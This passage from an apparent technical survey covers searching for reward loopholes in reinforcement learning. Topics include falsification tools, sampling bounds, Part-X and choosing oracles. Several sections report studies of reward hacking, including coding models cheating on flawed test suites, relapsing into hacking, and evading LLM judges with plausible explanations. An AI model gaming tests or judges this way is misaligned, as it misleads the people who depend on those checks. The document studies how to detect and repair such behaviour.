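| In a line of five cars, the last gap regularly reaches 8 and holds for 5 seconds | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 1 (1,387) | 8 (44) |

Random search does surprisingly well on the upper three rows. It beat annealing on the first two and was slower but more reliable on the third. It does worse where violations are rare, as in the last two rows. The Bayesian entry was handicapped because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the same model. Its averages also seem to include failed attempts, since the mean and median differ even where it succeeded only once. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because the tools differ too much in what they support and in how much tuning they need.

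The description of the inputs can matter more than the method. In the competition's other format, where each team chooses its own description, random search found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in only three of ten attempts, after 932 simulations on average. Background knowledge also matters. GLLMPro, which prompts a language model with the names of the signals to generate inputs, found a violation of the speed limit of 120 on its first simulation every time.

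In 2025, a tool called FReaK pushed a simulated steam condenser out of its permitted pressure range in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average (Khandait, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*). FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulator and uses that model to calculate promising inputs. It did not enter the 2026 competition, and none of the tools that did could push the condenser out of range, so anyone who looked only at the 2026 results could have mistaken the condenser for safe.

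### Searching for high reward and a violated formula

A standard falsifier would look for the wrong behaviour on the race track. Let d be the distance to the finish along the track, in steps. The formula ◇(d < 1) then means that the car eventually finishes, and its robustness value is 1 minus the smallest d in the run. With the original reward and L = 12, four behaviours compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Return | Robustness value |
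|---|---|---|
| Stalls at the start | 0 | −11 |
| Circles the first checkpoint | 24.4 | −7 |
| Drives the whole track | 10.75 | 1 |
| Takes the short cut | 9.80 | 1 |

Minimising the robustness value leads to the stalled car, which is only a training failure. The circling combines a negative robustness value with a high return, so the search should solve a different problem:

minimise ρ(φ, τ) over all configurations, subject to G(τ) ≥ b,

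where τ is the run, G(τ) is its return and b is a bar for what counts as high. A single bar for all configurations would not work well, because the return for driving the whole track falls as the track gets longer. It is better to set the bar separately in each configuration, at the return of some known good behaviour there.

The search could also combine both aims by minimising ρ − λG, where λ weights the return, but this brings back the scale problem. With λ = 1, circling scores −31.4 and stalling −11, so the search finds the loophole. With λ = 0.1, circling scores only −9.4, so the search finds the stalled car again. Corso and colleagues describe a similar weighted sum that favours disturbances likely to occur in practice. Such a term would be useful here too, because a loophole that needs a rare configuration is less urgent to repair.

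The formula must also be strict enough to rule out exploits. The short cut reaches the finish, so it satisfies ◇(d < 1), and a search using this formula will never report it. To catch it, the designer would have to add that the car passes both checkpoints, but a designer who had thought of that requirement might already have included it in the reward.

### A fixed policy or a new one for each configuration

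Running a policy in a configuration takes one simulation, so it is practical to test thousands of configurations, but the result depends on what that policy has learned. Suppose a car trained at L = 12 under Repair 1, which rewards each checkpoint only once, learns to drive the whole track and would do so at any length. A search over all nine lengths with this car finds no failure, even though the short cut has the higher return on the three longest tracks.

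The opposite error is also possible. A policy may fail in a configuration unlike anything in its training simply because it does not generalize. Requiring a minimum return should remove most of these cases, provided the threshold is realistic.

Training a new policy in every configuration would expose the shortcut, but at a million steps per run, as in the button-pressing task, searching 1,500 configurations would take 1.5 billion steps. Results also vary between runs, so a careful search would need several runs per configuration.

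A sensible compromise is probably to search with the fixed policy first and then continue its training in a few suspicious configurations, for example where a scripted bad behaviour earns nearly as much as the policy. This search can still miss exploits, because the policy will not learn a shortcut it never tries during the extra training.

### Three studies of falsification with learned policies

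Most published work keeps the policy fixed during each search, and most of it repairs something other than the reward. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) is the closest to the loop in this reference. It used Bayesian optimisation to test trained policies for four standard control tasks, varying settings such as the starting state, the mass of a cart or the length of its pole to search for cases where the policy broke a written safety requirement. Each search ran up to 200 simulations. Each part of the requirement had its own statistical model, and the search removed every failure it found from the space so that it would continue elsewhere.

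To repair the policy, they trained a helper policy that starts just before the point of failure and receives a penalty for violating the requirement. They then adjusted the original policy towards the helper's actions on the failed runs. The reward for the task stayed as it was, and the change was to the policy. For comparison, they also trained new policies from scratch with the penalty, with and without the counterexamples in the training data. The numbers are failures found:

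| Task | Original policy (average) | New policy with penalty | New policy with penalty and counterexamples | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174 | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 45 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 5 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, another 200 iterations of the search found no more counterexamples for the repaired policies, but its table lists 89 for the pendulum. The two middle columns are more interesting for reward repair. Adding a penalty to the reward is the simplest kind of reward repair, and on its own it achieved nothing, according to Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta because the disturbances never occurred in training. With the counterexamples in the training data, the same kind of penalty removed all failures in two tasks and most of them in a third. This is some evidence that it helps to train in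 the stored configurations after each repair, although the walker hardly improved.

Few of the failures in this study are clearly reward loopholes. For the pendulum, the requirement is that the reward stay above −300, so every violation is a low-reward run by definition. In the lunar lander, however, some runs earned more than 200 for a successful landing that violated the requirement because it was too far from the flags. A loophole search should target this combination of high reward and a violated requirement, which an ordinary falsifier found here without being designed to look for it.

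Müller and colleagues also left the reward unchanged, but used the counterexamples to change the training data. Their agent steers a ship on the open sea with one other ship nearby. It must follow three traffic rules, written in STL, for giving way when crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. At regular intervals during training, CMA-ES searched for movements of the other ship that would make the current policy break a rule. The other ship also had to obey the rules, so the search could not succeed simply by having it ram the agent. The resulting scenarios replaced the oldest ones in a pool used for further training.

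A rule of the form "if two ships meet, give way" also holds when the ships never meet, so a search for violations could waste time on runs without an encounter. Müller and colleagues therefore added a large constant to the value of every such run, which made the search bring the ships together before it tested the agent's response. A search for reward loopholes would need the same precaution if its requirements were conditional.

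They compared the result with agents trained on 10,000 random scenarios, using five training runs of each kind and another 10,000 random scenarios as a test:

| | Random training scenarios | Falsifying training scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with an encounter | 31.5% | 42.9% |
| Rule followed when crossing | 93% | 96% |
| Rule followed head-on | 96% | 98% |
| Rule followed when overtaking | 78% | 94% |

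The gain is largest in overtaking, where the results also became much more consistent, with the standard deviation between training runs falling from 29.1 to 2.9 percentage points. However, the test used a random sample rather than a new search against the finished policies, so it is unclear how they would perform under such a search.

The increase from 31.5 to 42.9 percent in the first row of the table may have a harmless cause, but it could also come from a loophole in the reward. The reward includes a bonus for handling an encounter correctly, a penalty for handling it wrongly, and nothing when there is no encounter. An agent that has become good at giving way can therefore gain by steering into encounters it could have avoided. Müller and colleagues agree that an agent should neither avoid encounters nor bring them about. This behavior would not be visible in the compliance figures. Detecting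 it would require searching for scenarios with a high reward and an unnecessary encounter.

Chang and colleagues changed neither the reward nor the policy nor the training data. Their work is purely about the search. A hostile car drives in front of others that follow standard rules for keeping their distance and, on the wider road, changing lanes. Its task is to cause a crash among them while staying safe itself. They trained the hostile car by reinforcement learning and compared it with the cross-entropy method, with 1,000 samples per run and four runs each:

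| Scenario | Search method | Counterexamples per run | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single lane | Learned attacker | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes | Learned attacker | 155 | 7.2 |

The learned attacker did clearly worse than the older cross-entropy method on the single lane, where crashes are easy to cause. It did better when it could also steer, but its simulations still took over three times as long. At those speeds, cross-entropy would find about 193 counterexamples an hour and the learned attacker about 77. Cross-entropy is therefore hard to beat when searching for loopholes with a fixed policy. If every evaluation includes a training run, the search method's own running time hardly matters, and the number of evaluations is the better measure.

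### When there is no formula

All of these searches need a written requirement. Without one, a designer has to judge the behaviour, and the problem is choosing which environments to show the designer.

He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* answers it with an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which is to treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective rather than as the objective itself. A designer tries out a reward in a few environments and keeps it because the behaviour there looks right, so the reward is informative about those environments but may be uninformative elsewhere. In the standard example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward contains no penalty for lava only because there was no lava in the environments the designer had in mind.

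In mathematical terms, the probability that a designer with true objective r writes the reward r′ is proportional to

exp(β × the return under r of the behaviour that r′ produces),

where the return is taken in the environments the designer had in mind, and β describes how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true objective after seeing r′.

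For example, suppose a car receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. At the start, the true objective is equally likely to be one of two: either puddles do not matter, or driving through one reduces the reward by 5. The designer can choose between a reward that ignores puddles and one that penalises them. On a dry road both lead to the same behaviour, so the designer's choice reveals nothing about the true objective and the odds stay at 50:50.

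Now the road has a puddle, and a detour around it lowers the value of the trip by 2. The detour is worth 8 whether or not puddles matter, while driving through is worth 10 if they don't matter and 5 if they do. With β = 1, a designer who doesn't mind puddles would choose the penalty with a probability of 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, and one who does mind with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. The probability that puddles matter starts at 50 percent, then rises to 89 percent if the designer chooses the penalty or falls to 5 percent if the designer keeps the old reward. On average, the designer's choice provides about 0.6 bits of information, compared with none on the dry road.

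He and Dragan's method makes this comparison for many candidate environments and proposes the most informative one. This tends to be an environment where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, so the current reward may well be wrong there. The designer looks at the behaviour in that environment and revises the reward, as the loop requires. The method then updates its probabilities and proposes the next environment. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in held-out environments more quickly.

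The method has to compute the best behaviour for many rewards in many environments, which was feasible because the car planned its route without any training. The list of possible rewards is a more basic limit. If none of them accounts for puddles, a wet road doesn't distinguish between them, so the method has no basis for proposing it.

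## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search for reward loopholes has to cover both the environment configurations, which vary in things like track length, starting position and weather, and the strategies a policy could learn within each one. The strategies within a single configuration usually far outnumber the configurations. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to choose an action for every state, or about 10⁶⁰, and a training run tries only a tiny fraction of them. Sampling theory handles configurations fairly well but is much less useful for strategies.

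### Sampling configurations at random

Ten parameters with ten levels each make ten billion configurations. At one simulation per second, testing them all would take 317 years, so in practice a designer tests a sample. If a fraction p of the configurations lead to failure, the chance that n independent random samples all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples falls to 5 percent when the failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n samples without a failure, 3/n is thus a 95 percent upper bound on p. For 1,500 simulations, that bound is 0.2 percent. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which is 3.5 percent for the same number of simulations. The 3/n bound is tighter because it uses the fact that there were no failures.

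A small sample with no failures is weak evidence that a repair works. On the race track, the first repair left the shortcut as the best strategy at three of the nine lengths. Five random lengths, drawn with replacement, miss all three with a probability of (6/9)⁵, or about 13 percent. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after five draws without a failure is 45 percent (3/n is too crude for such a small n), which is above the true rate of 33 percent. A designer who reported only "five tests, no failures" would have made the repair look much better than it was.

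A low failure rate also does not mean that failures are hard to cause. Random search never pushed the simulated car above 120 in the 2026 falsification competition. If it used its whole budget of 15,000 simulations, the bound on the failure rate is 3/15,000, or 0.02 percent. That bound may well be right for random throttle and brake settings, but a driver who floors the accelerator exceeds 120 every time.

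The 3/n bound holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. Suppose it rains in 5 percent of real journeys, but a designer makes it rain in half of the tests. Rain is then ten times as common in the tests as in real journeys, and dry weather is about half as common. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on real failures that need rain is 0.3/n, a tenth of 3/n. The bound on all real failures is 5.7/n, because dry journeys have a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This technique, called importance sampling, makes rare failures easier to find, but the designer has to know both distributions, and every configuration that can fail must have some chance of appearing in the tests.

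### Why an optimising search gives no such bound

An optimising search chooses its next input based on earlier results, so its simulations are not independent samples. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, writes the chance of missing every failure in a form that covers this case too:

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ),

where rᵢ is the chance that simulation i finds a failure, given that all earlier ones found none. For independent random samples, every rᵢ equals the failure rate. For an optimising search they can all differ, and the overall failure rate no longer determines them. If simulated annealing settles in a harmless local minimum after 300 simulations, rᵢ may be zero for the remaining 1,200, however common failures are elsewhere.

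An optimising search may still be much better at finding failures, as the competition showed, but when it finds none, the result has no simple numerical meaning. A designer who wants both an effective search and a bound can set aside part of the budget for independent random samples and calculate the bound from those alone.

### Measures of coverage

Another approach is to measure how well the tested configurations fill the space. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures. *Dispersion* is the size of the biggest gap, measured as the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. *Star discrepancy* is the largest difference, over all regions considered, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume.

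For example, take a single parameter between 0 and 1 and five tests:

| Tested values | Dispersion | Star discrepancy (over intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the value 1 is 0.5 away from the nearest test. The interval from 0.1 to 0.5 contains all the tests but only 40 percent of the space, so the discrepancy is 0.6. Spreading the same number of tests evenly, as in the second row, improves both measures.

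Neither measure needs a probability distribution, but good coverage takes many tests when there are many parameters. Five tests are enough to get within 0.1 of every value of one parameter. Doing the same for ten parameters at once takes 5¹⁰ tests, about 9.8 million.

Even full coverage rules out failures only if the robustness value changes slowly enough between configurations. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every configuration is within a distance h of a tested one. If every test has a robustness value above L × h, then no configuration fails. However, L is usually unknown for a black-box simulator, and no finite L exists if the robustness value jumps.

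A search can also use coverage to decide where to look next. The lecture slides *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, by Eberhart and Sprunger, explain a method that Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues published in 2017. It divides the space into rectangles with different average robustness, samples more in those with many empty cells or unusually low robustness values, and starts local searches from the most promising points. In the experiments, it found failures where other methods got stuck in local minima. If a counterexample exists that violates the requirement by some margin, the method is guaranteed to find it with a fine enough grid, but nobody knows in advance how fine the grid has to be.

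### Part-X: estimating the risk in untested regions

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, set out to answer what an engineer may conclude when a falsifier uses up its budget without finding a failure. Their method divides the configuration space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimisation usually uses, to the robustness values in each box. Part-X then repeats these steps:

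1. Sample more points in each undecided box, choosing some of them where the model expects low robustness.
2. Classify the box as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest value is above zero, or as failing if even an optimistic estimate of its highest value is below zero.
3. Split every box that remains undecided, unless it has reached the minimum size.
4. Spend a few samples on the classified boxes and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.

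The result is a map of safe, failing and undecided regions, with an estimate of the share of the volume that fails.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 whose autopilot must avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. They varied three starting angles and repeated the experiment at several starting altitudes, with 50 runs of Part-X at each and up to 5,000 simulations per run. For comparison, they sampled uniformly:

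| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Uniform runs that found a crash | Failing share, Part-X (per million) | Failing share, uniform (per million) | Lowest altitude reached in Part-X (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 679 | −38.5 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 4.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
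| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

At 2,338.4 feet, uniform sampling found no crashes although they were possible. Part-X also uses information that a count of failures leaves out. Neither method found a crash at 2,338.5, 2,350 or 2,400 feet, so the 3/n bound is the same at all three. But the closest approach to the ground was under an inch at 2,338.5 feet and 62 feet at 2,400, and the Part-X estimate falls as that distance grows. For very rare failures, the Part-X estimates seem too high, which is at least an error on the cautious side. At 2,338.2 feet, Part-X's estimate of the failing share is about five times the one from uniform sampling.

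The probabilities assume that the simulator is deterministic, that the robustness value is bounded, and that the space divides into regions within which that value is smooth. The theory also assumes that the settings of each Gaussian process, such as how quickly values may change with distance, are known, although in practice they must be estimated from the data. The failing share is measured by volume, so it equals a failure probability only if all configurations are equally likely. The F-16 test had three dimensions, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave random systems and higher dimensions to future work. A search that trains a new policy in every configuration would run into both limits, because training gives different results from run to run.

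### Loopholes that need one rare condition

A loophole may depend on a single condition, such as an unlocked gate that opens a short cut on the race track. If the loophole needs three of the ten parameters at one particular level each, it occurs in one configuration in a thousand, and 1,500 random samples have a 22 percent chance of missing it. If it needs five, the chance of missing it is 98.5 percent. If the robustness value stays the same until the last condition is met, it does not show that the search is getting close to the loophole.

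Aguilar Martín studied this problem in *code world models*, which are programs that predict how an environment will respond to actions. A language model writes the program, and a planner uses it to choose actions. The usual acceptance test compares the program's predictions with a sample of real runs. Here the reward is correct and the error is in the model of the environment, but as with a flawed reward, an optimiser exploits whatever the random test missed.

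In the simplest experiment, a cart moves along a line with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right. A wall blocks the way to the large reward. The program leaves out the wall but is otherwise exact, and the acceptance test consists of 40 runs with random actions:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that all 40 miss it | Return with the faulty program | Return with the correct program |
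|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 | 17.77 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 | 17.77 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 | 17.77 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 91% | 0.94 | 17.77 |

When Aguilar Martín repeated the test 300 times with the wall at 8, the test accepted the faulty program in 67 percent of cases, close to the predicted rate. The planner then drove into the wall in every episode and stayed there, still predicting the large reward. At most about one random run in a hundred hit the wall, so a failure rate measured under random behaviour gives little idea of the rate after optimisation.

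The same thing happened when language models wrote the programs from a description that left out the wall. In 20 of 40 independent samples, no run had hit the wall. All 20 resulting programs passed the test, but the planner got stuck with every one.

A stricter comparison would not have helped. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted prediction error from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the chance of detecting the missing wall stayed the same, because the program was exactly right everywhere else. More runs do help, but with the wall at 8 it takes about 260 to reduce the chance of overlooking it to 5 percent.

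Smooth errors are easier to find because they cannot be arbitrarily small in extent. Suppose neither the program's predictions nor the true outcomes change by more than L per unit of distance, and they differ by η at some point. Away from the edges of a space with k dimensions, they must then differ by more than ε over a volume of at least

((η − ε)/L)ᵏ.

With η − ε = 1 and L = 2, the minimum volume is 1/8 in three dimensions but only about 1/1000 in ten. A wall that stops the cart instantly has no finite L, so the formula gives no minimum volume. Dispersion and Part-X are also uninformative in this case, because a tiny harmful region with a sharp edge can lie between the tested points, and a smooth model fitted to the harmless results around it will predict that it is harmless too.

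Aguilar Martín calculated that, for the cart, the acceptance test rules out an error as large as the missing wall, with high probability, if L is at most 5.77. But the region covered by this guarantee contains only 1.9 percent of the points that the misled planner looked up in its model. The rest were where the test had checked little or nothing, and a policy trained on a faulty reward has the same incentive to go there.

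### Strategies that a stronger optimiser would find

The 3/n bound can also apply to training runs. If ten independent runs with the same settings all produce acceptable policies, the exact upper bound on the share of such runs that would end in an exploit is 26 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 runs. If each run also uses a new random configuration, the bound covers both sources of variation, but it still applies only to that learning algorithm, network size and length of training.

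The classic evidence for this limit comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, and in some tests by training them for longer, allowing finer actions or providing better observations. For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt.

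In one example, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck on the ramp. A search that used only the small networks would have found nothing wrong with this reward, and extrapolating from their behavior would not have predicted the change.

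More capable agents did not always do worse on the true objective. In the Atari game, larger networks flew better and scored higher on it, though some agents found a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

Later results from language models are similarly mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and the gap between the two was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but the lowest rate for any combination of model size and reward design was still 11.9 percent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to answer consistently reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none with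 models of 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23 percent on average. So greater capability does not reliably make reward hacking worse, but results from a weaker model can overstate or understate the hacking in a stronger one.

The length of training also affects what a search finds. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on a test suite with three deliberate flaws. In their main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, performance on a complete test suite peaked around step 100. Sustained hacking, which they define as hacking in at least 25 percent of attempts in two consecutive evaluations, began only around step 164, so a search that stopped at step 100 would have missed it. The hacking rate eventually reached about 65 percent.

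Beigi and colleagues found earlier signs, however, by showing the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asking whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Some versions of the model cheated in fewer than 5 percent of their own attempts but already answered these questions well. Twenty training steps later, they cheated in 37 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent for versions that had answered badly. Such questions could help researchers detect a strategy before the policy uses it often, at least for the three known flaws in this study.

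A model can also switch from hacking to honest solutions and later return to hacking, as happened in training runs described in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). On easier tasks, one model stayed honest while another still relapsed. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions counted towards each update, both relapsed sooner. A search that ends in the honest phase would find nothing, and task difficulty affects how long that phase lasts.

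### What to report after a clean search

A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to see what the search could have missed. For the race track after the first repair, tested at five random lengths, it might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | Track lengths from 6 to 30 steps, in multiples of 3 |
| Sampling distribution | Uniform, with replacement |
| Result | No failure in five samples; 95 percent upper bound of 45 percent |
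| Trained policies | None; exact calculation of the best policy at each length |
| Optimiser strength | Exact optimum for a discount factor of 0.99 |
| Left out | Longer tracks, other cars, steering errors, any moves besides driving, circling and the short cut |

For a trained policy, the optimiser entry should include the learning algorithm, the network size, the number of steps and the starting model. The starting model matters because a search that starts from a fresh model could miss an exploit that a model with a different history would find quickly. Beigi and colleagues also took a model that had learned to cheat and trained it on a correct reward for 80 steps, and its hacking rate fell to 3 percent. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

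The results of an optimising search belong in a separate entry, without a failure rate. It also makes sense to test the search on a reward with a known loophole. If it cannot find the circling under the original race-track reward, its failure to find anything under the repaired one is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

The entry for what the simulator leaves out is the hardest to complete, because the designer may not have thought of the missing dimension. If every simulated road is dry, the failure rate on wet roads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and more dry-road simulations would not narrow that range.

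## Deciding whether a high-scoring behaviour is a loophole

A search returns behaviours with a high reward, and some of them are good behaviours rather than loopholes. The difference was obvious on the race track. For a long patch to a web framework, or a ship that gives way a little late, the designer needs an oracle to decide whether the behaviour meets the intended objective. The usual choices are a formula, a reference solution, a person's preference and a language model acting as a judge.

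### What a wrong verdict does to the repair

An oracle can raise a *false alarm*, which makes the repair forbid good behaviour, or *miss* a loophole and leave it open. A single badly chosen formula can cause both errors. Suppose the designer of the race track writes the objective as ◇[0,25](d < 1), meaning that the car must finish within 25 steps. Driving the whole of a 27-step or 30-step track violates this formula, while the short cut always satisfies it. Under Repair 1, which rewards each checkpoint once, the best policy takes the short cut on the three longest tracks, so every run finishes in time and the loop would stop and accept the faulty reward. Under Repair 2, which also requires both checkpoints, the best policy drives the whole of every track and violates the formula on the 27-step and 30-step tracks, so the loop would reject the correct reward.

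False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as repairs reduce reward hacking. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a detector that finds 68 percent of shortcuts while a model writes code, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At those rates, if 20 percent of runs contain shortcuts, 94 percent of flags are correct. Once repairs have reduced that share to 1 percent of runs, only 41 percent of flags are correct, and a designer who adds every flagged run to the regression set will mostly be forbidding legitimate behaviour. Counterexamples from late rounds therefore need more careful confirmation than early ones.

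### Four oracles

| Oracle | Cost of a verdict | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic formula | Almost nothing, once written | A limit that is too strict | A requirement nobody wrote | Anything the simulator does not record |
| Reference solution | A few program runs | A valid solution that differs from the reference | A difference on an input nobody tried | Qualities that do not affect the output, such as readable code |
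| Human preference | Minutes of a person's time | Noise and taste | A fault that is hard to see | How good either behaviour is on its own |
| Language-model judge | A few cents | Unusual but honest work | Cheating with a plausible explanation | Any evidence missing from the prompt |

It is hard to know whether a formula is the right one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag and signal temporal logic formulas that restricted one team's plans. For each formula, they asked whether every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer yes, no because some plan loses, or no because no plan satisfies the formula. On average, they got 45 percent right. They did well when the correct answer was yes, but when a formula allowed losing plans they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when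 right. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

This bias towards approval produces misses, in which the designer approves a formula that allows a loophole. Training helps only somewhat. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew a related logic and still found misconceptions about operators as basic as "eventually" and "until".

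A reference solution avoids the need for a specification written in logic, but it is only one of many possible solutions. Coding benchmarks often take their tests from the change that a project's developers made. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) points out that such tests can be too strict because the developers wrote them to check that particular change. A correct solution with a different design may fail.

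Tests also omit much of what maintainers require of a patch. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects and grades their patches by running each project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A rejected patch is not necessarily an exploit, since the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

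People find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score them, but a reward learned from correct comparisons can still be wrong. In an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a baseline method learned from 1,800 comparisons that visiting more tomato plants is better, and the resulting reward function rewarded the agent for staying at a single plant instead of watering them all.

How well a language-model judge does depends heavily on what it sees. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript of the agent's run and the outcome, but no record of what happened on the machine or how the grader arrived at the reward. The model was right 36 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. It missed 65 percent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs. The judge in *hacktrace* did far better. A human annotator who had not seen its labels agreed that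 a shortcut had taken place in all 40 cases of hard-coded answers where the agent could not edit the tests, and in 88 percent of a mixed group where it could. (The annotator used a language model to help read the code, so the two were not fully independent.)

Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. Yet each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases, and where the two models agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23. The human sample was small and aimed at disagreements, so it gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy.

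*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges tended to wrongly call a run harmless when the user in the transcript had approved it, or when the agent had admitted that its code was inefficient. Judges who got it right usually quoted the specific lines where the cheating occurred. Removing the agent's commentary from the transcript and requiring a quotation for every verdict would probably help.

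### Why not train on the check?

One objection to the repair loop is that an oracle able to decide whether a behaviour meets the objective could supply the reward itself. The designer could give a reward of 1 for every attempt the oracle accepts and 0 for the rest. Any policy with a nearly maximal return would then almost always satisfy the oracle, so the search for loopholes, the repairs, and the original reward with its checkpoints and bonuses would all be unnecessary.

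*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, some of which have a visible reward and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms earned high rewards but performed poorly in several of these, including a boat race. The paper considers the objection that it is unfair to blame an agent for maximising the reward it got when the designers had already written down a better one. It replies that the tests represent a wider class of problems, and that an agent trained using the performance function would have solved only the test.

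The objection is correct that the loop cannot certify a reward beyond what its oracle can judge, so the loop is no more accurate than training on the oracle directly, where that is possible. If a check is complete, quick to run and easy to learn from, it is better to train on it. Repair 2 on the race track comes close to this, because it rewards the finish only if the car has passed both checkpoints. How useful the loop is depends on how often a check fails to meet one of these conditions.

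A common reply is that a pass-or-fail check gives the agent too little to learn from. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) tested this on ten tasks written in signal temporal logic for a point moving in a plane. With only the robustness value as the reward, agents succeeded in 11.7 percent of cases. Adding a penalty for entering forbidden regions raised this to 46.9 percent, and adding a reward for getting closer to the next target raised it to 84.6 percent. The full method reached 89.0 percent.

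However, the full reward is a weighted sum, and the formula only measures success at the end, so the reward is again a proxy and the formula is the oracle. In this environment, the agent gets 20 for reaching a subgoal and loses 3 per step after breaking a rule. Going by those two numbers alone, an agent that could not otherwise reach its last subgoal in time would gain by breaking a rule up to six steps before the end.

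In *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) saw this danger when they trained hostile cars to cause accidents without breaking traffic rules. They require the penalty for breaking a rule to exceed Nλ, the most a car can earn for its goal over N steps at up to λ per step. Their first case study used a goal reward of 10 and a violation penalty of 100, which meets this condition only for episodes of fewer than ten steps.

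The agent also needs memory, as it did for the race-track repairs, because the robustness value depends on the whole run. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the formula into an automaton that tracks which requirements are still open and how long each has been running. The agent sees this record, and the automaton supplies the reward. The paper proves that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In five simulated control tasks, its agents satisfied a formula with a time limit almost always, while agents trained on robustness values did much worse. The two groups also had different kinds of memory, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

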